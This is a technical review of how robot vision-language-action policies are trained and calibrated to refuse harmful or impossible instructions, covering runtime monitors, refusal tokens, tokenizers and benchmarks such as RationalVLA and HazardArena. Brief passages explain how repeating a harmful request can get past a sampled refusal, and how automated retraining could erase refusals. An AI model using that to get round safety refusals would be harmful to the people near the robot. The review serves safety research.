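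These figures are too optimistic for a robot. If it holds still between votes, the image barely changes and the second vote adds little information. If it continues, the second vote is more informative, but the robot has taken another step toward an outcome that may be harmful. Waiting for a second vote is safer at the start of an episode, when the gripper is empty, than when a knife is already moving toward someone.

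Robot failure predictors use similar methods. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) combine two scores, one for how unfamiliar the camera images are and one for how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. Their method adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. A refusal system could similarly require the token and a separate hazard detector to agree, which would help most if the two made different mistakes.

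Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor whether a learned safety measure still holds, using a rule that limits false alarms. A running score starts at 1. At each step, the monitor multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 when the observation suggests a problem, and raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α. If the factor averages at most 1 during normal operation, given everything observed so far, the chance of a false alarm is at most α over the whole episode, however long it is. In a test with a VLA, the monitor reduced unsafe episodes when combined with a prepared intervention, and took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

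The same rule could count refusal votes. Let v be 1 when the policy votes to refuse and 0 otherwise, let q be the false vote rate, and let λ control how strongly a vote counts:

factor = 1 + λ · (v − q)

With q = 0.01 and λ = 5, a vote multiplies the score by 5.95 and a step without one multiplies it by 0.95. For α = 0.05, the alarm level is 20. Two votes at the start bring the score to 35, so the robot refuses. If the first 30 steps have no votes, the score falls to 0.21, and the robot then needs three votes in a row to refuse. The effect of a single false vote fades over the following steps.

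The 5% limit holds only if the chance of a false vote stays at or below 1% whatever has happened before. This condition fails with the red cloth, because one false vote makes the next much more likely.

#### Setting the threshold on whole episodes

A developer can calibrate the threshold on complete episodes by running the policy on valid tasks, recording the highest refusal probability in each episode, and setting the threshold at the highest value recorded. This requires no assumptions about how errors within an episode are related, because only the episode's maximum counts. After 99 episodes, the chance that a new episode on a valid task exceeds the threshold is at most 1%, because each of the 100 episodes is equally likely to contain the highest value.

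This guarantee holds only if new episodes resemble the calibration episodes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states the same condition for its VLA failure monitor, whose threshold varies during an episode. Its main results are averages over permitted false alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. These rates would be far too high for a robot that is supposed to carry out most of its instructions, and stricter limits require more calibration episodes.

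A strict limit on false refusals also lets more harmful instructions through. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system that instead limits the share of unsafe episodes that pass without a warning, and tightening this limit can cause more false alarms. A developer could calibrate a refusal token to limit either kind of error, but only a policy that separates safe from unsafe episodes well can meet strict limits on both.

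#### Latching the decision

A latch keeps the robot stopped after it refuses, until a person gives a new instruction or resets it. This matters most for a token that replaces a single action without ending the episode. Suppose a policy refuses a harmful instruction with probability 0.9 at each step. Over 60 steps, the robot would make about six movements without a latch, but only 0.11 on average with one, because the first refusal would stop it. In RT-1 and RT-2, "terminate" already acts as a latch because it ends the episode.

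Latching does not prevent false refusals, and it makes each one more disruptive because a person has to intervene. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) observes that stopping mid-task can also be unsafe in itself, for example if the robot drops a bottle it is holding.

A latch that lasts only until the next instruction leaves another gap, because a user can repeat the request. Xhonneux and colleagues tested chat models against this by sampling up to 16 answers to the same harmful prompt. If a robot samples its decision and refuses with a probability of 0.9 each time, it has an 81% chance of starting the task at least once in 16 attempts. If it instead uses a fixed threshold, it responds the same way to the same image and instruction, so the user would have to change the wording or the scene to get a different result.

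## Rejection outputs trained into robot systems (2025-2026)

Several research groups have trained robot systems to reject instructions. *RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the closest equivalent to a refusal token. Its language model ends each answer with one of two new tokens, ACT or REJ, and REJ stops the arm. Other systems reject instructions in words or through an extra navigation action. Most of the instructions these systems learned to reject are impossible, such as a request to move an object that isn't there, and only a small share are harmful.

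### How RationalVLA rejects an instruction

RationalVLA combines two networks. LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, receives a camera image and the instruction. A separate policy, 3D Diffuser Actor, controls the arm. This policy predicts the gripper's position and rotation as continuous numbers, so both tokens had to go into the language model's vocabulary. The system then works as follows:

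1. The language model writes a short answer. For a valid instruction, it typically begins "Sure, I will", repeats the task and ends with ACT. For a defective one, it begins "Sorry, I can not", repeats the task and ends with REJ.
2. After ACT, the software takes the network's internal vector for that token and converts it into a form that the policy accepts. This vector, z, replaces the text of the instruction as the policy's input.
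3. After REJ, z consists entirely of zeros and the current task ends.

The zeros are an input to the policy and not a movement, so they don't by themselves keep the arm still. The training loss, with the published weights, is

L = L_policy(z_ACT) + 100 · L_language + L_CLIP(z_ACT)

The first term trains the policy to reproduce demonstrated movements when it receives the ACT vector. The second is the usual cross-entropy loss on the answer, with a high weight because the two tokens are new. The third keeps the ACT vector close to an encoding of the task description. No term trains the policy to respond to zeros, so the software probably stops the arm by ending the task.

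Jain and colleagues put their refusal token at the start of a chat model's answer, but REJ comes at the end, after the model's opening "Sure" or "Sorry" has largely determined it. A developer who wanted an adjustable threshold would have to apply it to that first word. The sentence may still help, because the model already associates "Sorry, I can not" with declining from pretraining, while a new token has no such association. When Song and colleagues removed the conversational phrasing, the average number of tasks completed in a row fell from 2.26 to 1.48. That average depends on the robot's skill as well as its refusals, so the drop doesn't show how much the phrasing helped with rejection.

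The language model runs less often than the policy, which keeps using the latest ACT vector between runs. This gives the system fewer chances to reject a valid task by mistake, but a new hazard cannot trigger REJ until the language model runs again.

### Relabeling recordings to get refusal data

Song and colleagues built their dataset, RAMA, by replacing the instructions attached to existing recordings of robot movements from CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a sliding door, lights and three colored blocks. For four kinds of defect, a program swapped an adjective, noun or verb for one that doesn't fit the scene, so "go push the blue block" became "go push the orange block". OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the unsafe and nonsensical instructions.

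| Kind of defect | Training | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 1,452 | 20 | "Open the red drawer" |
| Physical (shape or size) | 1,302 | 18 | "Lift the red triangle block" |
| Semantic (absent object) | 1,205 | 40 | "Push the red computers to the right" |
| Motion | 756 | 26 | "Tie the red block" |
| Safety | 1,085 | 25 | "Insert the red block into the LED socket" |
| Out of context | 1,140 | 30 | "Harvest the moonlight to water the invisible plants" |
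| Mixed | 7,313 | 0 | Several words replaced at once |
| Total | 14,253 | 159 | |

Relabeling takes little effort, and it pairs the same images with both valid and defective instructions, so the model cannot learn when to reject from the image alone. The text alone might be enough, however. CALVIN's four environments differ in texture and layout but have the same furniture and blocks, so an orange block is always absent. A model could learn to reject any instruction that mentions one without using the image.

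The dataset also avoids the problem of rare refusal labels, because defective instructions made up 30% of the training mixture and each answer contains only one decision to accept or reject. Training RationalVLA, with LoRA for the language model, took 36 hours on eight high-end processors.

Safety instructions are 7.6% of the training set, and many of them are not clearly harmful. The prompt asked GPT-4o for unsafe instructions that could not be executed in CALVIN, but also for instructions that were "clear and executable by the robot" and inherently unsafe. The published examples reflect this confusion, and none is as clearly harmful as an instruction to hand a knife to a baby. "Overturn the desk to create more space on the floor" would be dangerous in a real room, while "Replace robotic arms with human hands" is merely impossible. A robot should probably obey "Stop remote control program"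 if it comes from its operator.

### What RationalVLA's results measure

Each simulated test begins with a defective instruction, followed by a chain of five valid tasks in unfamiliar wording. The chain ends at the first failure, and the main score is the average number of tasks completed in a row. The defective instruction isn't scored, so the robot's response to it affects the result only if it interferes with the later tasks. In one example, RoboFlamingo, a competing VLA, was told to move an orange block that wasn't there. It put the red block in the cabinet instead, so it could not do the next task, which was to lift the red block from the table.

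The table compares these results with results from tests in which all the instructions were valid. GPT-4o was prompted to judge instructions before they reached 3D Diffuser Actor, and was not trained on the defective ones.

| System | First task, valid only | First task, after a defective instruction | Tasks in a row, valid only | Tasks in a row, after a defective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
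| 3D Diffuser Actor alone | 65.2% | 43.7% | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o and 3D Diffuser Actor | 65.2% | 64.3% | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% | 2.48 | 2.26 |

RationalVLA leads the GPT-4o combination by 0.96 tasks with defective instructions and by 1.06 without them, so better rejection doesn't explain the lead. The lead comes mostly from understanding unfamiliar wording. With CALVIN's original wording, RationalVLA completed 3.53 tasks in a row, compared with 3.35 for 3D Diffuser Actor alone.

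Song and colleagues report no rates of correct or false refusal. Their breakdown by type of defect again counts tasks completed in a row, with the best results for out-of-context instructions and the worst for impossible motions. But the first-task figures allow a rough estimate of missed refusals. 3D Diffuser Actor on its own lost a third of its successes when a defective instruction came first. If it acted on every defective instruction, about a third of those mistakes spoiled the next task. RationalVLA lost 8% of its successes, so it acted on about 25% of defective instructions if its mistakes spoiled the next task equally often, or 8% if they always did.

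The same calculation gives 1% to 4% for GPT-4o. These estimates are based on the assumption that missed refusals caused the whole loss, although false refusals or differences in training between the two tests could explain part of it. Even so, they are no evidence that the trained token rejected instructions more reliably than a prompted judge.

The policy on its own also had some refusal training, since Song and colleagues had fine-tuned it to hold still by outputting static actions when an instruction was defective. It had the largest loss in the table, either because it still moved after defective instructions or because it sometimes held still after valid ones.

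The researchers tested three two-part tasks on a real arm, each with a defective instruction followed by a valid one. RationalVLA completed the second part in 80% of trials, the GPT-4o combination in 8.3% and the policy alone in none. In a similar test with only valid instructions, the rates were 85%, 16.7% and 16.7%, so most of the difference was again present when there was nothing to reject. The trials provide some evidence that RationalVLA uses the image, because "Lift the watermelon" was valid in one test and defective in another, where there was no watermelon. The other two defective instructions involved a missing cup and a watermelon out of reach, and none of the three was unsafe.

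### Systems that reject in words

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the rejection rate of a later system in *End-to-end Listen, Look, Speak and Act*. They trained the model, ELLSA, to take spoken instructions, answer in speech and control a simulated arm. They adapted four of RAMA's kinds of defect but left out safety. ELLSA rejected all 160 defective test instructions, so its true miss rate for similar instructions is probably below 2%.

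ELLSA also started moving within a second of a valid instruction in 96.4% to 100% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks. Some of the remaining episodes may be late starts, so the false refusal rate was at most 3.6% in any set. The defective test instructions cover the same simulated tasks and kinds of defect as the training examples, so the perfect score on them may not carry over to a new environment.

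ELLSA works in one-second blocks. In each block, it produces text or a silence token and then action tokens, which can therefore depend on the text. When it rejects an instruction, the text gives a reason and the action part contains dummy tokens that cause no movement. Unlike "terminate", a rejection doesn't end the episode, so ELLSA has to keep producing dummy tokens in the following blocks.

Wang and colleagues also trained ELLSA to output "Action Cancelled" and stop moving when a person interrupted a task with a command such as "Pause here". It did so in 94.3% of tests, and it never stopped by mistake when the person asked an unrelated question or was silent. A failure rate of 5.7% is too high for an emergency stop, but the result shows that a robot model can learn to stop partway through a movement as well as at the start.

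In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to detect false premises, correct the user in words and, where possible, act on a plausible alternative. Their partly synthetic dataset pairs valid instructions with ones that refer to absent objects or conditions. They report that training improved false-premise detection by 58.89% over baselines and successful responses by 27.89%. Because these figures are improvements, they don't show how often the model correctly rejected an instruction. The abstract of the August 2025 preprint gave larger improvements, of 97.56% and 50.78%.

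Missing objects are among the easier cases for robot planners. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke and colleagues found that six vision-language models withheld execution in an average of 41.3% of cases when the object was missing, but in only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description, because they usually picked one without asking. GPT-5.4 was no more cautious than its smaller versions, and raising GPT-5.4 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its rate of withholding execution from 14.8% to 9.8%. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning leads models to devise workarounds.

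The large improvement from prompting is hard to interpret because the benchmark contains no valid instructions, so a planner that rejected everything would score 100%. The benchmark also leaves out harmful instructions.

### A navigation agent that gives up too early

A robot arm can often see at once that an object is missing, but a robot moving through a house may have to search first. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that move between fixed viewpoints in scanned buildings. At each step, the agent moves to a neighboring viewpoint, stops and identifies the target object, or outputs NOT-FOUND. NOT-FOUND is in the same list as the movements and the ordinary stop command, much like a refusal value in RT-2's termination slot.

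A language model created impossible instructions by replacing the target in existing ones with a plausible object that was absent from the room. For example, a request to turn off an exhaust fan in a laundry room became a request to sit on a stool. An object detector then checked that the new target was absent. The training set has 2,362 pairs, each with one possible and one impossible instruction that start from the same place and lead to the same room.

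Su and colleagues added NOT-FOUND to DUET, an existing navigation network, and trained the network to imitate reference searches. DUET often stopped searching too early. In unfamiliar buildings, it reached the right room in 53.8% of episodes, and in 33.8% of all episodes it also made the right decision. It was therefore right in about 63% of the episodes in which it reached the room, compared with about half for guessing.

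Su and colleagues attribute the early endings to imitation learning. Many search paths are reasonable, and the demonstrations don't mark when a search is complete. A finished manipulation task usually looks different from an unfinished one, because the can is in the gripper or the drawer is closed, but a fully searched kitchen looks the same as one with a corner left to check. The agent therefore can't reliably tell from the current image when to output NOT-FOUND, and it needs a record of where it has looked.

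The proposed remedy, a system called ROAM, uses a trained navigator to find the room. A language model then directs the search inside it while an object detector checks every view. ROAM can output NOT-FOUND only when the search meets a stopping condition, such as having no viewpoints left to visit or using up its search budget. The table gives the results in percent.

| Agent | Reached the room | Reached it and decided correctly | Objects seen in the room | REV-SPL |
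|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET with NOT-FOUND | 53.8 | 33.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 6.1 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 5.6 |

REV-SPL is a score that penalizes unsupported decisions. An episode scores zero if the agent misses the room or decides wrongly. Otherwise, the formula simplifies to

score = C · min(p / ℓ, ℓ / p)

where C is the share of the room's objects that the agent saw, p is the length of its search and ℓ is the length of the reference search. An agent that outputs NOT-FOUND after a tenth of the reference search scores at most 0.1, even if the object is absent. Searching ten times too long has the same effect, which is why the GPT-4o version scores lower than the GPT-3.5 version despite making more correct decisions.

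ROAM searched more thoroughly than DUET, but once it was in the right room, it decided correctly only 64% to 66% of the time. Su and colleagues also examined why the GPT-3.5 version sometimes output NOT-FOUND for an object that was present. In 55.7% of these false refusals, the agent had failed to navigate to the right room. Another 31.0% came from problems recognizing the object, and 13.3% from poor control of the search. A robot arm could also wrongly reject an instruction as impossible because its gripper is blocking the camera's view of the object.

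This is a reason to give a robot arm separate refusal tokens for impossible and harmful instructions. The software could block the "impossible" token until the robot has looked in the relevant places, such as inside a drawer, and allow the "harmful" token from the first step.

### Above the controller or inside the action string

REJ and NOT-FOUND are single discrete outputs that end the current task, like "terminate" in RT-1 and RT-2, but they never signal success, as "terminate" can. REJ covers two kinds of instruction, and the sentence before it in the output only repeats the request, so the log would not show whether the robot had rejected an instruction as harmful or as impossible.

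The main difference is that REJ belongs to the language model's vocabulary, above the network that controls the arm. It doesn't compete with movement bins for probability, and output constraints designed for movements can't block it. It also works with policies that output continuous numbers.

The drawback is that the policy below the language model cannot itself refuse. Once it has an ACT vector, it keeps moving until the language model runs again or the task ends. The judge that Chen and colleagues tested is also above the policy, but it replaces each rejected action with a fixed refusal action.

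In OpenVLA, the language model itself produces the movement tokens, so a refusal token could belong to the language vocabulary and control the arm directly. RationalVLA suggests that a language model of this size can learn accept and reject tokens from about 14,000 relabeled instructions. But an OpenVLA-type model would have to decide whether to accept or reject at every control step, with images that change as the arm moves. RationalVLA's results don't show how often a model would reject valid tasks under those conditions.

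## Action tokenizers after fixed bins, and learned signals that a task is done (2025-2026)

RT-2 and OpenVLA use fixed bins, with one token for each component of each movement. Since 2025, many policies have instead predicted whole action chunks, either as compressed tokens or as continuous numbers. A refusal token would go in a different place in each format. Researchers have also given policies separate signals that a task is finished, and their results show how well a policy can learn a stop signal that isn't part of a movement.

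### FAST turns a chunk into a compressed string

Fixed bins work poorly for robots that move at high frequency. A two-armed robot folding shirts at 50 steps per second needs 700 tokens for one second of movement. Consecutive steps are also so similar that a policy can reach a low loss by copying earlier tokens. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, report that policies trained on such bins made no progress at folding shirts. Their own tokenizer compresses the chunk with the cosine transform, which JPEG also uses for images:

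1. Rescale each movement component so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data become −1 and 1.
2. Apply the cosine transform to each component. This replaces its values over time with coefficients, the first for the average level and the later ones for increasingly rapid changes.
3. Multiply the coefficients by 10 and round them to whole numbers, which turns most of them into 0.
4. Put the coefficients of all components into one list, starting with the slowest changes.
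5. Apply byte-pair encoding, which replaces frequent runs of numbers with single tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024.

Suppose one component has rescaled values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 over four steps. The transform gives 0.70, −0.22, 0.00 and −0.02, which become 7, −2, 0 and 0. Decoding them returns 0.22, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.48. On real data, FAST needs an average of 53 tokens for one second of shirt folding. For a single arm clearing a table at 20 steps per second, it needs 28 instead of 140.

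The number of tokens varies from chunk to chunk, so the string needs an end marker or something equivalent. With one-second chunks, the marker would appear about once a second, whether or not the task is finished. A developer could also let the policy decline by producing the marker first, which leaves the string empty. No movement is encoded as an empty string, but the software might still turn one into a movement. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) lists padding among possible repairs for malformed FAST output. If the software padded an empty string with zeros, every component would decode to the middle of its range. For a range of −20 to 30 mm, the arm would move 5 mm at every step.

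Malformed strings can be common. *OAT* (2026) explains that each FAST token stands for a varying number of coefficients, while the decoder needs an exact total. If the policy chooses a token for two coefficients where the correct one stands for three, all later coefficients shift by one place and the total is too small. *ReAT* (2026) reports that one policy trained to stack buckets produced strings with the wrong number of coefficients for 87.7% of 300 test chunks when the system sampled tokens, and 83.7% when it took the most probable ones. All 300 strings made from the expert's own movements decoded correctly, so the errors came from the policy's predictions.

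That failure rate is probably unusual, since FAST policies do well in many other tests. However, *ActionCodec2* (2026) also found that FAST performed better with software that salvages malformed strings. A robot that treated every undecodable string as a refusal would have refused more than four out of five bucket-stacking chunks, so a refusal needs its own token.

Pertsch and colleagues overwrite the least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary, as OpenVLA does, and a developer could overwrite one more to make a refusal token. If the refusal token came first, the software could stop there and skip the decoder. Stopping early would also save time, because a chunk usually takes 30 to 60 tokens and about 750 milliseconds to generate.

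### Learned codebooks leave no string unused

Other tokenizers replace the fixed cosine formula with trained networks. In *ActionCodec*, an encoder network turns the chunk into 16 vectors. The tokenizer then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of 2,048, called a codebook:

c_k = argmin_j ‖z_k − e_j‖

Here z_k is the k-th vector, e_j is entry j in the codebook, and the index c_k is the token. A decoder network turns the chosen entries back into movements. Some tokenizers, such as the one in *FASTer* (2025), use residual quantization, in which each codebook after the first encodes the error left by the previous one.

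A learned token doesn't stand for one component of the action at one moment, so there is no equivalent of OpenVLA's gripper slot with its unused values. *ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every string of codes decodes to a complete chunk. This prevents malformed strings but leaves no string free to signal refusal.

Reserving a string that never occurs in the demonstrations would be risky, because a policy could produce it by accident. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reconstruction* that policies routinely produce strings absent from their training data, and that these may still decode to valid movements.

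The refusal token would have to be outside the codebook. Lian and colleagues add the code indices to the language model's vocabulary, and a developer could add it the same way. As with OpenVLA, the software would have to intercept the refusal token before decoding.

An early end marker is a poor choice for tokenizers such as OAT, which order their tokens from coarse to fine. These tokenizers can decode a shortened string into a rougher version of the whole movement, so ending the string early already means less precision.

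Developers who want a refusal token don't have to return to fixed bins. Lian and colleagues trained the same language model with several tokenizers and tested the resulting policies on LIBERO's simulated tasks. The policies succeeded 94.8% of the time with their learned codebook and 92.1% with FAST. When they changed conditions such as camera position and lighting, the rates were 68.8% with the codebook and 64.3% with FAST.

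### An extra class in a grid, or an extra output

*Discrete Diffusion VLA* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 256 bins but predicts action values in a flexible order. The model, built on OpenVLA, arranges a chunk of eight steps as a grid of 8 × 7 = 56 cells, all masked at the start. In each of 12 rounds, it predicts the masked cells, keeps its most confident predictions and leaves the others masked. The grid has a fixed size, so it needs no end marker, and the only symbol besides the bins is the mask.

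A developer could add refusal as a 257th class, but any of the 56 cells could then contain it. If the software required all 56 cells to agree, and each independently had a 99% chance of being correct, it would recognize only 57% of intended refusals. If one cell were enough, a false refusal rate of 0.1% per cell would stop 5.4% of valid chunks.

A 57th cell that contains only "continue" or "refuse" would avoid both problems. However, the model masks a cell again if its confidence in that cell later falls below a threshold, so the software would have to stop as soon as the refusal appeared. Otherwise, a later round could replace it with "continue".

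The design also loses little accuracy when instructions are reworded, which matters because a refusal shouldn't depend on exact phrasing. On one set of tasks, rewording lowered its success rate from 96.8% to 96.0%, while the rate for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that predicts all its tokens in a single pass fell from 95.6% to 87.6%.

The main version of OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers, so a refusal would need a separate output. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes replacing the layer that scores tokens with a small network that takes the model's internal vectors as input. A yes-or-no classifier could use the same vectors to signal a refusal. Alternatively, a developer could use the version with tokens, which succeeded in 95.5% of LIBERO episodes in the results that Liang and colleagues collected, compared with 97.1% for the continuous version.

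### A termination head on a frozen policy

*SEES* (2026) adds a classifier of this kind to VLAs, including GR00T N1.5, but trains it to detect completion. The system splits long kitchen tasks into subtasks and uses the classifier to determine when to start the next one. The classifier, called a termination head, is a small network that takes the VLA's internal vectors as input. The VLA's parameters stay frozen during this training, so it cannot damage the robot's movement skills.

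The labels require no judgment about the task, because completion is defined as the last frame of a demonstration or the recorded boundary between two subtasks. The target probability rises from 0 to 1 over a 32-frame window around that point. Completion labels are rare, like RT-1's "terminate" labels, so the loss gives them up to 50 times the normal weight.

The robot moves on when the predicted probability is at least 0.95 for three steps in a row, and it discards the rest of the current chunk. This rule offers less protection than three separate checks, because the head predicts a probability for every action in a chunk at once, so the three values often come from the same camera images.

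The researchers compared the head with Qwen3-VL-32B, a general vision-language model. After each chunk, Qwen3-VL-32B received the instruction and three camera images and classified the subtask as complete or incomplete. The test covered 243 subtask attempts in 100 simulated episodes and used the simulator's success check as the correct answer.

| Measure | Termination head | Vision-language model |
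|---|---|---|
| Success or failure of each subtask (macro-F1) | 94.0% | 59.9% |
| False successes | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Average error in the time of completion | 10.8 steps | 112.6 steps |
| First failed subtask correctly identified | 92.0% | 45.0% |

Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score and weights successes and failures equally. The head did much better on all four measures, but it had been trained on demonstrations of robot tasks, while the vision-language model received no special training. The timing measure also counts a completion that a method never detects as detected at the time limit, so missed completions add large errors. *SEES* cautions that the results don't show a general weakness of vision-language models as monitors.

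Accurate stopping alone did not make the robot more successful. Before further training, splitting familiar long tasks into subtasks and using the head to switch between them lowered success from 10.2% to 9.5% for one VLA and from 20.4% to 17.6% for another. The separate instructions and additional stopping points may both have contributed to the drop.

The system's use of its stop signal would also cause problems for a policy that refuses by holding still. If the head does not signal completion before the time limit, the system counts the subtask as a failure. It then selects the subtasks that fail most often and trains the policy to complete them, so it would treat repeated refusals as a missing skill and train them away. A separate refusal output would let the developer exclude those episodes from training.

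### Stop tokens in plans and stored images of success

A policy can also learn a stop token without seeing the finished task. The planner in *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* reuses its end-of-message token to stop. It receives only the first image of a puzzle and must track its own moves. The puzzles involve crossing a grid without stepping into holes (FrozenLake), finding a path between walls (Maze), and carrying a printer to a table (MiniBehavior). The results table gives percentages of test puzzles, with a limit of 64 decisions per puzzle.

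| Puzzle | Correct stop | Early stop | Late stop | No stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 92.5 | 1.3 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Maze | 97.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| MiniBehavior | 90.3 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 0.2 |

The planner learned this from few examples. If the extra training reused all the original data, stop labels made up 2.4% of the examples for FrozenLake and 0.6% for MiniBehavior, with no additional weight. The FrozenLake share is close to the 2.3% estimated for RT-1 with one "terminate" label per episode. A planner can therefore learn a stop token from rare labels, at least in small grid worlds with exact rules.

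Late stops were more common than early ones in two of the three puzzles. A planner that stops late only wastes moves, because it has already reached the goal. A late refusal would be worse, because the robot would already have started the task it should have declined.

Completion can even be detected without training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing Precisely*, store camera images from successful episodes and compare each new image with them. They calculate the correlation r between the pixel values of two images and convert it to a score:

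S = (r + 1) / 2

If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the robot stops. On one set of LIBERO tasks, this rule raised OpenVLA's success rate from 83.2% to 85.6%. If the test used 500 episodes, the usual number for this set, the gain is 12 episodes and could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues combined the stopping rule with a method that corrects movements, success rose from 87.4% to 91.2%. They don't report how often the robot stopped at the right moment, so these figures measure the detector only indirectly.

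### Why permission is harder to learn than completion

These results show that a policy can have a reliable completion signal separate from its movements. None of the three studies included instructions that the robot should decline, so the results are not evidence that a policy can learn whether an instruction is permissible.

Task completion is easier to label than refusal. Every successful demonstration ends with a completed task, and a simulator can check whether the drawer is closed or the printer is on the table. Ordinary demonstrations contain no forbidden instructions, so someone has to decide which instructions the robot should decline, and people may disagree about the borderline cases.

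Completion also leaves visible evidence in the scene or follows from the robot's own moves, whereas permission can depend on a small detail or on the instruction alone. Images of the same table with a knife or a spoon on it differ in only a few pixels, so they would get nearly the same similarity score. The image comparison used by Zhang and colleagues also ignores the instruction, so it could not distinguish a request to give the knife to a cook from a request to give it to a baby.

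The VLA may also represent task progress but not danger. A policy needs some information about progress to choose its next movement, and a termination head can read that information. Behavior cloning on permitted tasks doesn't create a similar need to represent danger. Information about danger could remain from the vision-language model's pretraining, but a good termination head doesn't show that it does.

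A developer could test this with little compute by adding a second head to a frozen VLA and training only the head on first images paired with both permitted and forbidden instructions. As with a refusal token, the test should include types of hazard absent from training.

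## Training a policy to decline from harmful-instruction demonstrations (2026)

A robot policy can learn to decline harmful instructions if its training demonstrations include examples of them. Chen and colleagues added recordings to the demonstrations in which an arm approaches a hazard and turns back. In simulation, one policy's rate of completing harmful instructions fell from 22% to 1%, and another's from 33% to 4%. These recordings teach a movement rather than a reserved refusal token, but they could also supply the labels for one. There appears to be no published trial of such a token in the action vocabulary of a model like RT-2 or OpenVLA.

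### Paired scenes and three measures

The recordings come from HazardArena, a simulated benchmark with 51 hazardous scenarios covering food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, electricity and injury to people. Each scenario has a safe counterpart that requires the same movement and differs only in an object or a target and the corresponding words of the instruction. The main tests use ten of these pairs.

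Chen and colleagues record three stages, called "attempt", "commit" and "success". A robot reaches "attempt" when its gripper comes within 10 cm of the object. It reaches "commit" when the gripper or the object enters a region where harm is imminent, such as the space at the mouth of a glass, even without a firm grasp. "Success" in an unsafe scene means that the harm has happened. Each stage counts only after the one before it, so the success rate can't exceed the commit rate, which can't exceed the attempt rate. A policy that holds still never reaches "attempt", while one that approaches and turns back may reach "attempt" but not "commit".

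Ranking policies by success rate alone can give the wrong order. When the instruction was to push an object into a power outlet, two VLAs, NORA and VLA-Adapter, succeeded in 34% and 36% of episodes. But NORA committed to the action in 62% of episodes and VLA-Adapter in 46%, so NORA came close to causing harm more often but was worse at the last step.

### Safe practice also improves harmful skills

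Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 100 safe demonstrations for each of ten tasks, with no unsafe instructions, and compared early and final versions of each model. One unsafe task was to put something harmful, such as medication, into a drink. The completion rate for this task rose between the early and final versions from 0% to 5% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 1% to 18% for VLA-Adapter, from 2% to 27% for NORA and from 0% to 34% for Physical Intelligence's π0.

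The table shows the final versions, averaged over the ten pairs, in percent.

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe attempt | Unsafe commit | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 43 | 13 | 6 |
| VLA-Adapter | 25 | 70 | 44 | 22 |
| NORA | 28 | 69 | 50 | 23 |
| π0 | 36 | 80 | 61 | 33 |

OpenVLA-OFT caused the least harm but completed only 7% of the safe tasks. The most capable policy, π0, caused the most harm. Each model's success rates on safe and unsafe tasks were within about five percentage points of each other.

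Even these small gaps are weak evidence of caution, because the unsafe instructions were new to the models and the safe ones were not. In the clearest case, putting an egg in a microwave, π0 committed in 11% of episodes, compared with 35% in the matching safe scene. It may have represented the danger or just been less practiced with eggs.

### Demonstrations that approach and turn back

To teach refusal, Chen and colleagues generated a new kind of demonstration automatically, so nobody had to steer a robot toward a hazard to record one. A motion planner starts the task as usual and moves the arm toward the relevant area, then returns it to a safe home position before it reaches the "commit" region. Each recording keeps its unsafe instruction, so the policy learns to respond to that instruction by moving the arm back.

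The researchers mixed these recordings with the safe demonstrations in equal numbers and retrained VLA-Adapter and π0. The mix also gave the policies contrast examples like those used for chat models. The results are in percent.

| Policy | Training | Safe success | Unsafe commit | Unsafe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, simulated | Safe only | 25 | 44 | 22 |
| VLA-Adapter, simulated | With refusals | 26 | 3 | 1 |
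| π0, simulated | Safe only | 36 | 61 | 33 |
| π0, simulated | With refusals | 36 | 6 | 4 |
| π0, real arm | Safe only | 46.0 | – | 39.6 |
| π0, real arm | With refusals | 47.4 | – | 0.4 |

The simulated results are convincing because commits fell by about nine tenths after the new training. Policies that had only become clumsier at the last step would still have committed often. The few times π0 did commit, it completed the harm in about two thirds of cases, compared with just over half before. The training therefore worked by keeping the arm out of the "commit" region and gave little protection once the arm was there.

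Chen and colleagues ran the real-world test on a Franka Panda arm with five groups of tasks, each with two safe instructions and one unsafe one. They ran every instruction 100 times, using a soft mannequin in place of a baby, a disconnected power strip and an unlit cigarette. Harmful completions fell from 198 of 500 trials to 2. The average success rate on safe instructions hardly changed, although the rate rose from 37% to 55% in the cigarette group and fell from 42% to 35% in the group about throwing away valuables.

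The valuables group also shows that demonstrations can teach a rule that a general-purpose outside judge does not apply. The vision-language model that the researchers had placed in front of a VLA caught none of the property hazards in simulation, and it rated throwing away valuables as low risk. π0 discarded valuables in 41% of the unsafe trials before refusal training and in none afterward.

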